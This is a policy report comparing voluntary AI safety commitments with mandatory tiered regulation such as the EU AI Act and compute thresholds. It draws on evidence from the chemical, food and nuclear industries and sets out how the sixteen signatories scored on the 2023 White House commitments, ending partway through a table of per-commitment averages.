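# Voluntary AI safety commitments, mandatory tiered rules and Singapore's approach

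## Voluntary commitments, binding duties and risk tiers

To get companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) to manage its risks, governments mainly either ask for promises or pass laws. A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise, for instance to test a new model for dangerous abilities before release. No law requires it, and breaking it carries no penalty of its own. A binding obligation is a legal duty that an authority or a court can enforce. Many recent AI laws are tiered, meaning that their duties grow with the risk of a use, the capability of a model or the size of its developer. The European Union (EU) brought the first comprehensive law of this type into force in 2024, and several other jurisdictions have followed. Singapore has no general AI law and relies on voluntary frameworks and rules for particular sectors.

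Much of the argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general models of their time, which a few companies build. One model can write software, summarise medical records and draft letters, and other firms build products on it. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that training fixes the model's capabilities and every product built on it inherits them. Older product rules cover one application at a time, which raises the question of whether the model needs rules of its own.

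### From a promise to a statute

The choice between voluntary and mandatory rules involves at least four questions: who writes the rule, who must follow it, who checks compliance, and what happens after a breach. Several kinds of rule fall between a bare promise and a statute, and they differ on these points.

| Form | Who writes it | Who must follow it | Who checks | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
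| Bare promise | Companies, often with a government | Nobody; companies choose to sign | Usually the company itself | Reputation |
| Promise enforceable as deception | The company | The company that made the promise | A consumer-protection agency | An order or a settlement |
| Guidance | A government body | Nobody | Nobody | Nothing directly |
| Technical standard | A standards body | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires it | The company or a certifier | A certificate, or a legal advantage |
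| Code of practice that counts as proof of compliance | Experts under a regulator | Companies that sign, though the law behind the code binds the rest too | The regulator | The easy route to proving compliance |
| Procurement condition | The state as buyer | Firms that sell to the state | The buying agency | The contract |
| Statute | A legislature | Everyone within its scope | Regulators and courts | Usually fines or other penalties |

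Purely voluntary commitments differ in who writes them and who checks them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which AI companies draft the commitments, define the risks, choose the criteria and judge their own results. Governments can also do the drafting. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) surveys several schemes, including a voluntary code for generative AI that Canada's government wrote in 2023. Outsiders can do some of the checking too. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 calls for an independent external auditor, although it creates no new regulatory requirements, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

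A company's voluntary promise can have legal consequences. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, can act against "unfair or deceptive" business conduct. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* defines deception as a material statement, omission or practice likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. The law firm article *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023) applied that reasoning to AI pledges. Its main precedent was a series of FTC cases against companies for falsely claiming to follow Safe Harbor, a voluntary programme for moving Europeans' personal data to the United States.

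Guidance is the most familiar kind of soft law, meaning guidance, codes and standards that a government issues or backs without giving them legal force. It may describe good practice in more detail than any statute (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*), but a company that ignores it faces no penalty. Guidance about an existing law has more weight. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has published guidelines on how it interprets the rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and go into many products. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to its *General FAQ* on those models, so a company that departs from them risks enforcement action.

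A technical standard is a detailed specification from a body such as the International Organization for Standardization. Companies adopt standards by choice until a legislature writes one into law, a technique that *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) calls incorporation by reference. In the EU's variant, the European Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write a standard that turns a legal requirement into technical terms, reviews it, and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that meets the standard then has a "presumption of conformity", which the Commission's *General FAQ* on standards says shifts the burden of proof to the authorities. The first such standard for the EU's AI Act is EN 18286, on quality management. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records its adoption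 in July 2026 and its legal effect from 14 October 2026. A company may still ignore EN 18286 and prove its compliance by other means.

Codes of practice under the AI Act work in a similar way but have a weaker legal effect, because the Commission reserves the presumption of conformity for standards. The Act binds every provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market, but signing the Commission's code for such models is voluntary. A provider can show that it complies by following the code, or it can choose "alternative adequate means" and argue to the Commission that they suffice.

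Governments can also set terms for AI companies when they buy AI, without passing a law that applies to everyone. A December 2025 memo from the US Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies' spending, sets out what agencies must require when they buy large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Vendors must disclose enough for the agency to judge whether the product meets the administration's "Unbiased AI Principles", which include truthfulness, according to Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025). The requirement is a binding contract term for companies that sell to the government and doesn't apply to those that don't.

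Even a statute may bind only weakly. A legislature may create a duty but leave the details to later rules, or bring the duty into effect years before the penalties. The EU's rules for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone under them until 2 August 2026. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 has no penalties for private companies. According to Prabhakar and colleagues, it instead uses guidance, requests for information and public disclosure.

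### Three ways of drawing tiers

A legislature that wants heavier duties for riskier AI has to decide what the tiers measure.

Use-based tiers classify a system by what it does for people, regardless of how it works. The EU's AI Act has four such tiers, and *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?* (Chee, 2026) gives examples. A spam filter carries minimal risk and no specific duties. A chatbot must tell people that they are talking to a machine. A tool that sorts job applicants' CVs counts as high-risk and will need activity logs and safeguards for accuracy and security. In the top tier, the Act bans some uses, including systems that manipulate people.

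Capability tiers classify a model by what it can do, regardless of how people use it. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so lawmakers often use the amount of computation used in training as a proxy. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, once its training exceeds 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model is less capable than presumed. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold as posing systemic risk.

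Tiers based on company size put the heaviest duties on developers with the most money. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 combines size with computation. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and reserves its fullest duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, measures size by audience and requires extra risk assessments from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

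Laws combine these methods freely. Schwab and colleagues coded the definitions of general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions. They also recorded whether a public authority names the systems individually and whether a rule depends on the kind of content a system produces, such as synthetic images.

### What a compute threshold measures

Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers, or parameters, until it predicts its training data well. Training compute is the total number of calculations this takes, whereas a computer's speed is the number it performs per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives a worked example with the Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres at the time. Each A100 can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, a developer would need some 53,000 chips to reach 10^25 operations in a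 week, or about 4,000 to reach it in three months. Real training runs fall short of a chip's peak speed, so a developer would need more chips than this.

The case for using this count as a proxy for capability starts with scaling laws, the observed pattern that a model's prediction errors shrink predictably as training compute grows. Smaller errors tend to go with better performance on practical tasks, and a more capable model can do more damage when it is misused or fails, partly because more people rely on it. Heim and Koessler accept that each of these links is loose and call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. The Commission's guidelines also describe it as an imperfect proxy.

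The other reasons for using compute are practical. A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts, because it has to budget for the chips, whereas a model can't be tested until it exists. Compute is easy to calculate, and cloud providers can confirm it without seeing the model's design. A company could escape a rule based on test scores by tuning its model to score badly, but cutting compute generally makes the model worse. Large runs are also expensive, which keeps universities and small firms below the threshold. Heim and Koessler estimated that chip rental would cost about $7 million for a run of 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, assuming optimistic prices and excluding staff and earlier experiments. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gave a higher estimate of tens of millions of euros for a run of 10^25.

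Which computation counts as training compute is partly a legal choice. Heim and Koessler would include only pre-training, the large initial run, because scaling laws describe that stage. The AI Act's preamble also includes synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, in which a developer trains the model further on narrower data.

Heim and Koessler want compute thresholds to serve as a first filter. Crossing one would trigger notice to the regulator and closer testing, and the test results would decide which safeguards the model needs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) separates compute thresholds from capability thresholds, which depend on what a model can do, and from risk thresholds, which depend on the harm it is likely to cause. Companies' own safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and how they will respond, rely mainly on capability thresholds.

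### Timeline, 2019 to September 2026

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the dates of the G7 code and the international summits, and Prabhakar and colleagues give the dates for the stages of the EU's AI Act. Lee and Chaudhry's *Obligations for general-purpose AI models* traces the Act back to its first draft, which left out general-purpose AI. Deloitte's *The GPAI Code of Practice* gives the date of the EU's code.

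- January 2019: Singapore publishes its first Model AI Governance Framework, as voluntary guidance.
- April 2021: The European Commission proposes the AI Act.
- 21 July 2023: Seven companies make voluntary commitments at the White House.
- September 2023: Canada issues its voluntary code for generative AI.
- October 2023: The G7 countries agree a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced models.
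- October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, with reporting duties above 10^26 operations.
- November 2023: Governments issue a declaration on frontier AI at the Bletchley summit in Britain.
- May 2024: Companies make the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit.
- May 2024: Colorado passes a law on high-risk AI, which it later replaces with a narrower one.
- 1 August 2024: The EU's AI Act enters into force.
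- December 2024: South Korea's National Assembly passes the AI Basic Act.
- January 2025: President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- February 2025: The AI Act's bans begin to apply.
- February 2025: The United States and Britain decline to sign the Paris summit declaration.
- May 2025: Japan's parliament passes the AI Promotion Act.
- 10 July 2025: The Commission publishes the code of practice for general-purpose models.
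- 2 August 2025: The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply.
- September 2025: California enacts Senate Bill 53.
- December 2025: Vietnam's National Assembly passes an AI law.
- December 2025: New York's governor signs the RAISE Act, on frontier models.
- January 2026: South Korea's AI Basic Act takes effect.
- January 2026: Singapore issues a voluntary framework for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own.
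- February 2026: More than eighty states and organisations endorse the New Delhi summit declaration.
- 24 July 2026: The EU publishes its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postpones several high-risk duties.
- 2 August 2026: The Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models begins.
- 4 August 2026: Companies review a draft US scheme for voluntary pre-release checks, with terms that Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported would stay private.
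- 29 September 2026: President Trump and leaders of six companies sign the White House accord on frontier models.

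## Arguments for and against relying on voluntary commitments

Defenders of voluntary commitments argue that promises can be made sooner than laws, draw on better information and do less damage if they are badly designed. Few of them argue that AI companies deserve special trust. Critics answer that a company will drop a promise once keeping it becomes expensive, if it faces no consequences for doing so. Much of this dispute is about how companies behave, which researchers have studied for decades in the chemical, food and nuclear industries.

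### The case for promises

A company can publish a safety commitment within weeks, while the EU needed more than five years to get from the first draft of its AI Act to the power to fine providers of general-purpose models. The United States may take longer. In *Governing AI Without Agencies*, Gavoor (2026) describes a slow and divided Congress. He also explains that companies can challenge federal agencies' rules more easily now that courts mostly no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of the law. Gavoor therefore expects industry self-regulation to be a main part of US AI governance in the near term.

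Law has often come late. The Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) gives the example of black lung, a disease of coal miners whose history goes back to the mid-19th century. Federal oversight of the coal dust that causes it began only in 1969. A defender of voluntary commitments can say that they would have covered part of that gap, but a critic can reply that mine owners had a century to make them. Commitments can also be explicit stopgaps. The companies that made commitments at the White House in 2023 said they intended to follow them until regulations on the same issues took effect.

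Companies also know more than governments about their own models. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, reports that most of the researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies building them, and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. City Journal's *A Roadmap for Sensible AI Regulation* concludes that nobody in government can work out what to regulate, so the industry must do so. Hatheway instead concludes that rules mean little if the only competent auditors work for the firms they audit.

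But a law can use companies' knowledge. Drug companies, for example, run their own clinical trials under a framework set by the US Food and Drug Administration. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy their services, so that officials choose the goals and specialists develop the methods. Jack Clark is a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. In August 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considered a similar scheme in which a private body would test models and a federal agency would make the final decisions. It accepted that such a body could update its methods almost as fast as the models change but, because of the history of self-regulation in the securities industry, doubted that the two roles would stay so clearly separated.

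Voluntary commitments also let companies try several ways of meeting a goal and aim at something other than avoiding lawsuits. This flexibility matters most early in a technology's life, when nobody can predict its effects. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is hard to change, a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980.

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, built a mathematical model around this problem. Two developers race for a large prize. A careful developer pays for precautions and moves at speed 1. A careless one pays nothing and moves at a faster speed s, but with probability p a disaster wipes out its winnings. The outcome depends on p:

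- If p is below 1 − 1/s, both developers do better on average when both are careless.
- If p is above 1 − 1/(3s), careful developers do better and others copy them without any outside pressure.
- Between these values, carelessness spreads even though both developers would gain from being careful.

With s = 1.5, the middle zone covers disaster probabilities from about 33% to about 78%. Punishing all carelessness helps in this zone but does harm below it, and regulators seldom know the disaster probability. Han and colleagues instead let developers agree to be careful and punished only those who broke an agreement. This improved safety in the middle zone more than general punishment did, and low-risk races stayed fast.

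The result favours promises backed by sanctions, and most AI commitments have no sanctions. The model also counts a disaster only as the careless developer's lost winnings and leaves out harm to bystanders. Including that harm would shrink the range of conditions in which carelessness benefits everyone.

A related claim is that early laws lock in early mistakes. *The effectiveness of mandatory v. voluntary food reformulation policies* (Gressier, Frost and colleagues, 2025) describes how Argentina turned voluntary salt targets into law. Food companies had helped to set the voluntary targets and found them easy to meet. About 85% of products already complied, and the law raised this only to 90%. Argentina then tightened the limits in 2018 and 2019, so the law did not lock in the weak voluntary targets.

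A legislature can also set the result it wants and let companies choose the method. Aragón-Correa, Marcus and Vogel (2020), in *The Effects of Mandatory and Voluntary Regulatory Pressures on Firms’ Environmental Strategies*, found that rules of this kind generally brought more environmental progress than rules that required particular technology. But AI thresholds can go out of date faster than limits on salt in food. A figure such as 10^25 training operations can become outdated while a parliament debates it, unless the statute lets an agency change it.

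Voluntary commitments can apply across borders more easily than laws, since a company can follow the same commitment everywhere it operates. The Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, an essay by the management scholar Andrew King, points to problems such as ocean fishing, over which no government has sufficient authority. Some of the studies that Aragón-Correa and colleagues reviewed found that multinational firms kept up responsible environmental policies in countries with weak rules, partly because a single policy is simpler to run. Others found that firms' environmental performance followed each country's legal requirements. A voluntary commitment also covers only the companies that make it.

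The last main argument is that small companies have fewer lawyers and less money, so the same paperwork takes a larger share of their budgets. Some critics of regulation suspect that big companies want it for this reason. City Journal warns of capture by the "loudest voices with the deepest pockets", and the Los Angeles Times column, which favours regulation, says that AI companies welcome rules as long as they design them.

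Lawmakers can exempt small firms from mandatory rules. Britain's levy on sugary soft drinks does this, according to Hashem, Burt and colleagues (2024) in *Outcomes of sugar reduction policies*, and some AI laws do it through revenue thresholds. Large firms can shape voluntary schemes too, and Aragón-Correa and colleagues think they have more influence over programmes started by a trade association. The evidence on whether regulation keeps newcomers out is mixed. An early study of US pollution rules found that they discouraged firms from entering the regulated industries, while later work with better methods found that they encouraged established firms to diversify into new industries. Neither result is strong evidence about AI start-ups.

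### The case against them

The main objection to voluntary commitments is that companies face no penalty for breaking them. A company can decline to sign, sign and do nothing, do part of what it promised, or act in a way that nobody can check, as *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* points out. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* compares six arrangements for governing AI and calls the leading laboratories' voluntary commitments the weakest design, but also the mechanism that in practice governs the most capable systems. Its ratings are one analyst's judgment.

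King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, explain that economists expect poor performers to join such a scheme to hide among good ones (adverse selection), and members to adopt the outward form of the code but skip the costly work (moral hazard). King and Lenox studied Responsible Care, which the US chemical industry's trade association launched in 1989, after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Every member of the association had to adopt six codes of practice. Companies assessed themselves, and by the time of the study the association had never expelled one for failing to comply.

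Other scholars expect such programmes to work through shame, shared values and the exchange of good practice. The chemical association held thousands of meetings a year, where leading firms could press those that lagged behind. A member of its board described the method as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". A further reply in the case of AI is that companies that break promises are still subject to ordinary law. In *Slippery slop*, former FTC chair Lina Khan lists product liability, negligence and consumer protection among the laws that already apply to them. She offers this as a reason to enforce those laws and pass new ones, and opposes leaving AI companies to regulate themselves.

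Vague wording makes a promise hard to break because nobody can say what would count as a breach. Responsible Care's pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, and King and Lenox observe that a company could satisfy it by using less office paper. But voluntary promises can be precise. Britain's voluntary salt programme set targets for 80 categories of food, and Hashem and colleagues report that salt in the relevant foods fell by 20–40%. Some vagueness in AI commitments may be honest, since researchers don't yet agree on how to measure several of the dangers. Statutes contain vague words too, but courts and regulators can settle what those mean, whereas a company usually decides for itself what its voluntary promise means.

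A company can rewrite its own voluntary commitments alone and whenever it chooses, and it has the most reason to do so when they start to constrain it. Defenders reply that commitments improve through revision, and that governments change their minds too. President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, for example, while the companies' 2023 White House commitments stayed in place. But an executive order is the easiest kind of rule to undo. To change a statute, legislators have to vote in public, and the new version applies to everyone.

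Competition also puts pressure on companies that mean to keep their word. Fauchet (2026) writes in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* that "voluntary limits reward whoever ignores them." A company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to one that doesn't. Companies that ignore the limits may even share the benefits. A study in the review by Aragón-Correa and colleagues found that after an accident, an industry's voluntary standards limited the damage to its firms, whether or not they had joined. A law removes the disadvantage of keeping a commitment within its territory. Hashem and colleagues note that no drinks company lost out by cutting sugar under the British levy, because its competitors faced the same charge. Fauchet also applies the argument to countries, so it is an objection to national laws too.

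The best reply to the free-riding argument comes from industries with only a few large firms. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) points out that failing to self-regulate often hurts the whole industry, so a big enough firm may gain from paying for more than its share of self-regulation. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* calls the leading AI companies hostages of one another and cites the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Support for nuclear power in the United States fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979, the year of the accident, although only one plant had failed.

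Finally, a promise can make a company look responsible without changing what it does. King and Lenox call an industry code a potential "smoke screen" because it makes good and bad firms look alike and gives each a defence after an accident. This appearance may also delay legislation. Khan cites Meta, whose self-governance schemes from around 2018 seemed intended to forestall government scrutiny. Gabriela Ramos, in *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong*, raises the same suspicion about proposals that AI company leaders made in 2026. However, a published promise gives journalists, researchers and employees a standard to hold the company to.

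### When keeping a promise pays

Several of these arguments fit into one inequality. The model and its figures are an illustration made for this text, and they don't estimate any real company's position. Let c be the saving from breaking a promise, q the chance that outsiders find out, R the loss of reputation if they do, and P the legal penalty. A company that cares only about money keeps its promise when

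c ≤ q(R + P).

Suppose that breaking the promise saves $50 million and that discovery would cost the company $100 million in reputation.

| Chance of discovery, q | Legal penalty, P | q(R + P) | Does the company keep its promise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $0 | $20m | No |
| 0.6 | $0 | $60m | Yes |
| 0.2 | $1m | $20.2m | No |
| 0.2 | $150m | $50m | Yes, just |

Without any law, a company keeps its promise once the chance of discovery, q, reaches 0.5. At q = 0.2, a $1 million fine adds only $0.2 million to the expected loss from breaking the promise, which is too little to change the company's decision. The fine would have to reach $150 million to have the same effect as raising q to 0.5. A modest law can still matter if it forces companies to publish test results or admit inspectors, because this raises q.

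The inequality assumes that a company decides once whether to keep or break its promise, and that it knows the numbers. In practice, managers have to estimate q and R, and may underestimate them. They can also lower q by disclosing little, or by wording the promise so loosely that no outsider could prove a breach. They can reduce R by rewriting the promise before they break it. The saving c also grows when rivals cut corners and the careful company starts losing customers.

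The model leaves out motives other than money. Some managers keep promises because they believe in them, or because their engineers would otherwise resign. It also leaves out harm to the public, so a promise that holds may still be too weak. And companies choose which promises to make. If they promise only what they already intended to do, c is close to zero and every promise holds without changing what the companies do.

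### Evidence from other industries

King and Lenox tested Responsible Care using the reports of toxic chemical releases that US law required from factories. These reports covered more than 95% of the chemical industry's production. They used data on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction. They then compared members of Responsible Care with other firms.

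Dirtier firms were more likely to be members, as adverse selection theory predicts. Members also reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members, but this finding is less secure because the gap was no longer statistically significant after controlling for fixed differences between firms. That test, however, relied only on firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox found no evidence that the programme had sped up its members' improvement.

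The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members kept to about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned public attention towards non-members. They also warn that members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier, and that the codes covered more than emissions.

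Later work has not settled whether voluntary programmes reduce pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and used statistical methods designed to separate the effect of joining a programme from the effect of which kinds of firm join. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) group that study with King and Lenox's as finding such programmes counter-productive, but cite others that found voluntary programmes quite effective in reducing pollution.

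After King and Lenox published their results, the industry added outside verification to Responsible Care, along with a system for disciplining firms that fell short, and in 2005 it made independent certification compulsory for every member, as *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* records. King's essay for the Tuck School of Business reports that members became more likely to have environmental management systems that reduced toxic waste. The reforms raised two terms of the inequality, the chance of discovery and the penalty for a breach, without a new law.

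Aragón-Correa and colleagues reviewed the empirical articles on environmental rules in leading management journals. They found that mandatory rules typically had a strong positive effect on firms' environmental performance, while voluntary programmes alone were unlikely to improve it significantly. The most widely studied programme was ISO 14001, an international standard for managing environmental impact that more than 300,000 firms had adopted by 2018. Most studies found that certified plants polluted about as much as uncertified ones, or more. The organisers had little reason to expel poor performers, since the standard's success depended on the number of firms taking part.

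The review doesn't show that laws always work. Many regulators lack the staff to enforce their rules, and the median fine from the US Environmental Protection Agency in 2008 was $2,300. The few studies of voluntary and mandatory measures used together all found positive results. But the review summarises studies without pooling their data, and most of those studies examined one programme in isolation, often in industries that were already highly regulated.

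Food policy offers a closer comparison, because Britain used both voluntary and mandatory measures to cut sugar over the same years. Hashem and colleagues found that total sugar sales from soft drinks fell by 34.3% between 2015 and 2020. The government announced a mandatory levy on soft drinks in 2016 and introduced it in 2018. A voluntary programme for other foods aimed to cut sugar levels by 20% and achieved a 3.5% cut. The products differ, however, and drinks makers could replace sugar with sweeteners.

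The review by Gressier and colleagues covered 71 studies of food rules, 12 of them on mandatory policies, and also found mandatory rules more effective. Governments often introduced them after voluntary ones had failed. New York City restricted trans fats by law after an education campaign to persuade restaurants to give them up didn't change the share using them. Many of the studies couldn't separate the effect of one policy from the effects of others introduced around the same time.

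The strongest example in favor of voluntary commitments is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which US nuclear companies set up in 1979 after Three Mile Island. Experts from each company inspect the others' plants. The Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), by a member of INPO's advisory board, credits INPO with making the industry safer over nearly five decades. King and Lenox also cite research that judged it highly successful, but they point out that nuclear companies were few and faced little competition, and that a federal regulator backed the inspectors. INPO twice passed its assessments to that regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

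Several studies in the review by Aragón-Correa and colleagues support the claim that promises work when companies believe a law will follow if they fail. The studies found that managers did more for the environment when they expected stricter rules. But a new law would burden the whole industry, so each company counts only its own share of the cost when it decides whether to break a promise, which weakens the threat. City Journal also quotes Gavoor's observation that outside regulation becomes less likely as an industry's own scheme proves effective.

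The INPO adviser doubts that the US government can still make a credible threat over AI, whoever is president. Under Britain's sugar programme, ministers also threatened to consider other measures if companies made too little progress, but they named no measure and no date. Companies missed the target by more than 16 percentage points.

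## The 2023 White House commitments and how companies scored on them

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made eight promises about AI safety. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* contains the full text of the promises and describes them as only a first step towards binding obligations. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined on 12 September, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) presented that round as a bridge to government action. Apple signed in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

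### What the companies promised

The companies committed to:

1. Test models through internal and external red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its flaws. The tests should cover weapons, hacking, control of physical systems, self-replication and social harms such as bias.
2. Share information with governments and one another about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards.
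3. Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, from hackers and insiders.
4. Encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, for instance by paying rewards.
5. Help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, through watermarks or records of origin.
6. Publish reports on new models' capabilities, limitations, suitable and unsuitable uses, and safety tests.
7. Prioritise research on societal risks, including bias and loss of privacy.
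8. Develop AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change, and support AI training for students and workers.

Where the July commitments mention particular models, they cover only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the text lists GPT-4 and Claude 2 as part of that frontier. Products already on sale were therefore exempt, and a company could keep releasing models slightly less powerful than the leader's without ever having to red-team them or report on them publicly.

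The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, instead covered models more powerful than the company's own most advanced one. A smaller firm therefore came within scope whenever it surpassed its own best model, however far it trailed the industry. But the September text also loosened some promises. Companies promised to red-team for the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and to share information only as far as privacy law and their contracts allowed.

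Under both texts, the commitments are a stopgap until regulations cover "substantially the same issues". Neither text specifies whose regulations count or who decides whether they cover the same issues. Congress has not replaced the commitments with a statute, so by their own terms they remain in effect.

The commitments also left out some of the hardest decisions. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, pointed out that they gave no guidance on when a company should publish a model's weights, a question on which Meta disagreed with most of the other companies. They also didn't connect red-teaming to release decisions, so a company could find a serious danger, release the model anyway and still have kept its promise to test. The promise about AI-generated content covered audio and images but not text.

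### How the promises became scores

Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani made the first comprehensive check of all sixteen signatories in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, based on the commitments' wording, and scored each company on all of them, for 480 scores in total. A company received a point only if its own published documents showed that it had done what the indicator described.

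Wang and colleagues collected documents up to 31 December 2024 and used an AI search tool to find ones they had missed. They excluded leaks and press reports so that each company controlled its own score through what it published. For indicators about a particular model, they assessed the company's flagship, such as OpenAI's o1 or Meta's Llama 3.3. Two of the four researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 76%. All four then settled the rest by discussion. Random guessing on yes-or-no questions would produce agreement about half the time, so judgement played a sizeable part.

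The commitment on model weights shows how a score arises. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the company's safeguards. Wang and colleagues drew three questions from the commitment:

- Does the company keep its weights in a secure environment?
- Does it have a programme to detect threats from insiders?
- Does it restrict access to the weights to staff who need it?

Only evidence about AI models or their weights counted, so general cloud security earned no points. Anthropic scored two out of three, with one point for its security controls on weights and one for its insider-risk programme. It missed the third because its published access rules didn't specifically mention weights. OpenAI and Microsoft also scored two, for secure environments and restricted access. Amazon and Google scored one each.

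The other companies showed less evidence of protecting their models. Cohere restricted access to its cloud systems, which Wang and colleagues didn't treat as equivalent to restricting access to weights. IBM and Nvidia sold security services to clients but didn't disclose whether they protected their own models the same way. Meta had announced plans for insider-threat detection but gave no evidence of carrying them out.

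These companies earned eight of the 48 available points, or 17%, and the other eleven scored zero. Those figures come from the paper's abstract. Its detailed tables also give Palantir all three points by default because it doesn't develop frontier models, which raises the average to 23% and leaves ten companies at zero. The 17% figure better measures what companies disclosed, because Palantir's points reflect no evidence about its security.

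### The results

The average company met 53% of the indicators, and no company met them all.

| Company | Signed | Member of the Frontier Model Forum | Indicators met (of 30) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | Yes | 25 | 83% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | Yes | 24 | 80% |
| Google | July 2023 | Yes | 23 | 77% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | Yes | 22 | 73% |
| Amazon | July 2023 | Yes | 20 | 67% |
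| Meta | July 2023 | Yes | 20 | 67% |
| IBM | September 2023 | No | 16 | 53% |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | No | 15 | 50% |
| Salesforce | September 2023 | No | 15 | 50% |
| Palantir | September 2023 | No | 14 | 47% |
| Cohere | September 2023 | No | 13 | 43% |
| Scale AI | September 2023 | No | 12 | 40% |
| Adobe | September 2023 | No | 11 | 37% |
| Inflection | July 2023 | No | 11 | 37% |
| Stability AI | September 2023 | No | 11 | 37% |
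| Apple | July 2024 | No | 4 | 13% |

These figures come from the paper's table of individual scores, while its text gives 37% for both Palantir and Scale AI. Apple had five months between signing and the cut-off date, while the other companies had more than fifteen.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association for AI safety that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The six members averaged 74% and the ten other companies 41%. Amazon and Meta scored lowest among the members. The paper's table shows that each met 20 of the 30 indicators, or 66.7%, though the paper elsewhere gives the lowest score as 60% and as 66%.

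Forum membership earned companies points because Wang and colleagues counted it as evidence for two indicators on information sharing. Removing those indicators narrows the gap between members and non-members only from 34 percentage points to 30. The companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69%, compared with 45% for the September group. But the July group consists of the six Forum members and Inflection, which scored 37%, so early signing by itself explains little. The Forum's members include the leading developers of frontier models, and the White House wrote the July text for models of that kind.

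The averages for each commitment varied even more.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score | Companies scoring zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | 6 |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% | 0 |
| Model-weight security | 3 | 23% (17% without Palantir's default points) | 10 (11) |
| Reporting of flaws by outsiders | 2 | 34% | 8 |
| Watermarks and records of origin | 4 | 92% | 1 |
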